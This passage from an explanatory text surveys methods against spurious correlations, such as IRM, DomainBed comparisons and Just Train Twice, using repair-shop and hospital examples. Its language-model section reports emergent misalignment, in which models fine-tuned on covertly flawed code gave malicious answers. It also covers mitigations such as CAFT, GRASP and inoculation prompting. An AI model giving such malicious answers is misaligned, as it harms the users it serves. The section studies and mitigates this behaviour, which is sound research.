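minimise over Φ and β: average over environments e of Rₑ(Φ, β)

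subject to: in every environment e, β is the best classifier for the features Φ

Φ is the part of the model that turns a case into features, β is the classifier that weighs those features, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e.

For example, in two phone repair shops, the battery reading matches the phone's condition 80% of the time, so its best weight is ln 4 = 1.39 in both. The appointment slot matches 90% of the time in the first shop and 70% in the second, so its best weight is 2.20 in the first and 0.85 in the second. No single weight for the slot is best in both shops, so a method that requires one must leave the slot out and use only the battery reading.

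Finding the exact solution is difficult, so developers usually turn the condition into a penalty:

average over e of [Rₑ + λ × ‖gradient of Rₑ with respect to β‖²]

The gradient is zero when no small change to the classifier would reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore grows when different weights would give a lower loss in an environment.

IRM can fail when there are several unstable cues. Suppose both shops also record which of two clerks took the booking, and the clerk matches the phone's condition 70% of the time in the first shop and 90% in the second. If the slot and the clerk are unrelated among phones in the same condition, the number of these two cues that point to a fault gives the same odds of a fault in both shops. When both cues point to a fault, for example, the odds are 9 × 7/3 = 21 to 1 in each shop. IRM would therefore keep this count as a stable feature,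 although it would be useless in a third shop that books at random and shares the work evenly between the clerks.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the ideal stable predictor if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise its solution relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those can have a lower training loss than the ideal one. A hospital's records may contain dozens of process variables, and few developers have data from that many hospitals.

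With non-linear models, a predictor can almost satisfy the penalised objective of invariant risk minimization (IRM) and be nearly identical to the ideal predictor in the training environments, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in an environment that is different enough. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy can be close to zero. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss obvious stable relations and do worse than ordinary training, even in very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples. It is also very sensitive to which cases are in the sample.

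### How hard is ordinary training to beat?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a standard comparison called DomainBed, with seven collections of images that each cover several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks, giving every method the same architecture and the same amount of tuning, and tested each network on a domain it had not seen:

| Method | Average accuracy in unseen domains |
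|---|---|
| CORAL | 67.2% |
| Ordinary training | 67.0% |
| Adversarial network | 66.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% |

In DomainBed, none of the eight special methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. This doesn't contradict the large gains Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO. DomainBed used the domains themselves as the groups, so group DRO had no information about which cases broke a correlation. DomainBed also measures average accuracy in a new domain, which can hide a large improvement for a small group. Only one of its seven datasets, the coloured digits, was designed around a spurious feature.

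On those digits, the result depended on how the researchers chose the settings. When they tuned on cases from the training domains, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Tuning on cases from the test domain raised these scores to 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM could therefore find much better solutions, but the researchers needed data from the test domain to identify them. A developer who has such data can often use them for training.

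The coloured digits also show the methods' clearest failures. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for the domain in which colour indicates the wrong class 90% of the time. Accuracy was 21.1% with ordinary training, 21.5% with IRM and 21.2% with group DRO, so all three models still relied mostly on colour. The paper's proposed method reached 59.9% and lost little accuracy in the other domains.

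The averages may be disappointing because a penalty makes the model fit its training data less well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that this extra error can hurt performance on both familiar and unseen data, and proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, attribute the varying results to a trade-off between fit and model complexity. They recommend ordinary training with a limit on complexity, tuned by leaving out one domain at a time.

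DomainBed gives only partial support for that way of tuning. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy with it and 67.0% when tuned on a random part of the training domains, but about four fifths of that difference comes from the coloured digits.

### When nothing is labelled

A developer who has no labels for the artefact or the environment can look for exceptions to the shortcut among a model's mistakes. In a method called Just Train Twice, the developer first trains a weak model, which tends to learn the easiest pattern, and then trains the final model, giving more weight to the cases the weak model got wrong.

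Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 phones, and the first model, which predicts from the appointment slot alone, gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If each of those 100 phones counts nine times when the second model is trained, the two groups have equal total weight, and the second model has to use the battery reading.

Now suppose that technicians entered the wrong condition for a random 5% of the phones. Of the 900 phones whose slot matches their true condition, 45 have a wrong label, so the first model appears to get them wrong. Of the other 100, it appears to get 5 right because their labels are wrong. It therefore appears to make 140 mistakes, 45 of which are only labelling errors. If each of the 140 phones counts nine times, wrong labels rise from 5% to 19% of the total weight. The slot now disagrees with the label more often than it agrees (1,260 to 860 by weight), so the second model may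 learn to predict the opposite of what the slot indicates.

Cases that are simply hard cause a similar problem. A phone with an intermittent fault may give a normal reading and have a morning appointment. The first model misclassifies the phone, but giving that case more weight in training doesn't help the second model if the record contains no sign of the fault.

The method also depends on the first model relying on the shortcut and getting the exceptions wrong. If it memorises the exceptions, it makes no mistakes on the training data and there is nothing to upweight. If it doesn't rely on the shortcut, its mistakes won't identify the exceptions. When the artefact has distorted the labels themselves, as with the late essays, a model that has learned the distortion appears correct when scored against those labels, and its mistakes will include the late essays that a grader marked fairly.

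### Settings still require labels

Methods that train without group labels usually still need them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares a wide range of methods and notes that all of them use group information for this choice. It involves deciding how long to train the first model and how much weight to give its mistakes, and average accuracy is a poor guide because it rewards the shortcut.

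Ordinary training still does badly for the worst group on the usual tests. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports almost the same worst-group figures for ordinary training on the bird and blond-hair photographs as Sagawa and colleagues did. It also adds tests in which the cases within a rare group change after training. Group DRO does not guarantee protection against such changes, because its objective covers only changes in how common each group is.

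Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods for image classifiers under conditions closer to those of a small hospital. Training data were scarce, and the artefact almost always matched the label in both the training data and the data used to choose settings. Earlier studies often chose settings using data with many cases where the artefact and label didn't match, which makes a method look easier to use than it is.

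The methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates altered images that would change the model's answer and adds them to the training data, much like the counterfactual pairs for reward models. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

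All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried labels from an automatic tool, which makes a heat map of the pixels behind each decision and clusters similar maps. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Having so few exceptions also made choosing settings for the correction methods unreliable. If a developer has only five late grants to tune on, one more correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points, so a setting may score best only by chance.

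### Removing a concept while a language model trains

Developers often fine-tune a language model, continuing its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The model can also learn something else that the examples have in common. In the best-known case, called emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

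Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trace the wider misbehaviour of models fine-tuned on flawed code to how the dataset's makers produced the examples. The makers had asked another model for code that seemed to come from someone deliberately hiding the flaws, so every example combined the coding task with malice. When the same flawed code came with an educational explanation, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

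Concept ablation finetuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, blocks such a concept during training. The developer finds a direction v in the model's internal activations that represents the concept, and removes that component from the activations h at chosen layers:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1, and h · v measures how strongly the concept is present. While the component of h along v is missing, the model can't use the concept to reduce its training error, so training doesn't strengthen the model's reliance on the concept. After training, the developer stops removing the component.

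The developer has to recognise the concept first, and the model may have had legitimate uses for it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, GRASP, that doesn't require labels. They fine-tune the model as usual, find the largest single pattern in how its weights changed, and discard the fine-tuned model. Then they fine-tune the original model again, but remove the part of each training step that follows this pattern. The model keeps what it already knew about the concept but doesn't become more dependent on it.

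GRASP was compared with published results for two versions of CAFT, which find the concept's direction in different ways. The dataset teaches the model to write flawed code, so the task score is the share of new prompts for which it does so. The model scored 39.9% before fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, direction from the main patterns of variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
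| CAFT, direction from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The same study also tested GRASP's training step with a direction found from labelled answers. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but after a second pass the figure was back to 3.3%. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to represent the same concept in new directions. Blocking one direction may therefore suppress a shortcut only temporarily.

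The researchers fine-tuned a small model on 3,407 human-written Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 33.6% to 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 39.7% with GRASP. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's directions reached 45.9%. On a scale from 0 to 5, the quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

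GRASP relies on the unwanted pattern being stronger than anything in the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that under this condition, and if the task is varied enough, the largest change in the weights points approximately toward the unwanted concept. A malicious tone in every example may meet the condition. A small penalty for essays late in a queue probably wouldn't, because a model trained on those grades has much more to learn about the essays than about the penalty. GRASP might then remove part of what the model learned about the task instead.

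### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

In inoculation prompting, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then omits that instruction afterwards. The method doesn't directly modify the model's internals. Two teams published the idea under the same title in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a spurious correlation. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others 0, 1 or 2. A tag on each review listed the subjects it mentioned, which made the shortcut easy to find. In the test data, the correlation was reversed.

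A model trained with prompts saying that reviews in the ambiance category had higher ratings did much better on the test than a model trained without that instruction. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions about the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt. The method also worked in a second version of the experiment, in which food was the misleading subject and the reviews had no tags.

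In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

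Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model that has just been asked for Spanish is already likely to answer in Spanish, so training on the example does little to change how it answers in general. Another of their experiments supports this. They taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters, and a prompt based on this invented association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. The remedy for essay grades that includes queue position as an input during training is similar. In both cases the input already accounts for the pattern, so training is less likely to link the pattern to something else.

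That explanation also suggests choosing the instruction that makes the untrained model show the trait most strongly. In the restaurant task, how strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training correlated at 0.90 with how well it worked as an inoculation. The correlations in three other tasks were between 0.57 and 0.69, and in a fifth case the method failed because the model didn't follow the instructions to begin with.

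Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In a mathematics task where the unwanted trait was agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues on other tasks suggest that the protection such instructions give may weaken with longer training.

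Some prompts may also still bring out the trait after inoculation. When Wichers and colleagues put the ambiance instruction back at test time, the inoculated model relied on the shortcut more than a model trained without the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts could still produce malicious answers from models they had inoculated against emergent misalignment, including prompts that were absent from training and did not ask for malice. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capital letters less well, but not a smaller Qwen model. The developer must know the trait in advance to write the instruction, so the method is a poor fit for an artefact that nobody has noticed.

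### Accuracy on familiar cases

Most of these methods make the model less accurate while the shortcut still works. In the original repair shop, a model that uses both the slot and the battery reading is right 90% of the time before the booking system changes and 50% afterwards. A model that uses only the battery reading is right 80% of the time throughout. If a share p of the phones arrives after the change, the first model's average accuracy is (90 − 40p)%, so ignoring the slot improves average accuracy only when p is more than a quarter.

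Reducing reliance on a shortcut can substantially worsen performance on the original problems. Tanaka and colleagues, who tested their models on optimisation problems with stretched values, also tried adding such problems to the training data. They studied three pairs of algorithms, and stretching leaves the right answers unchanged only for the pair that depends just on the order of the values. For that pair and one of the others, the added problems raised R² on stretched test problems from at most 0.28 to at least 0.53. But across their experiments, adding these problems lowered R² on the original problems by up to 0.31. Another option is to change the inputs. For the pair that uses only order, features computed from that order alone gave an R² of 0.66 on both original and stretched problems, below the 0.85 achieved with the shortcut on the originals.

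Tong and colleagues make this choice explicit when training robots. They look for the mixture of real and artificial videos that gives the best performance in new surroundings while limiting the fall in familiar ones to a fixed amount ε. A hospital could set a similar limit, such as a two-point fall in accuracy on its current patients. Measuring the gain is harder because it requires cases in which the artefact no longer predicts the answer.
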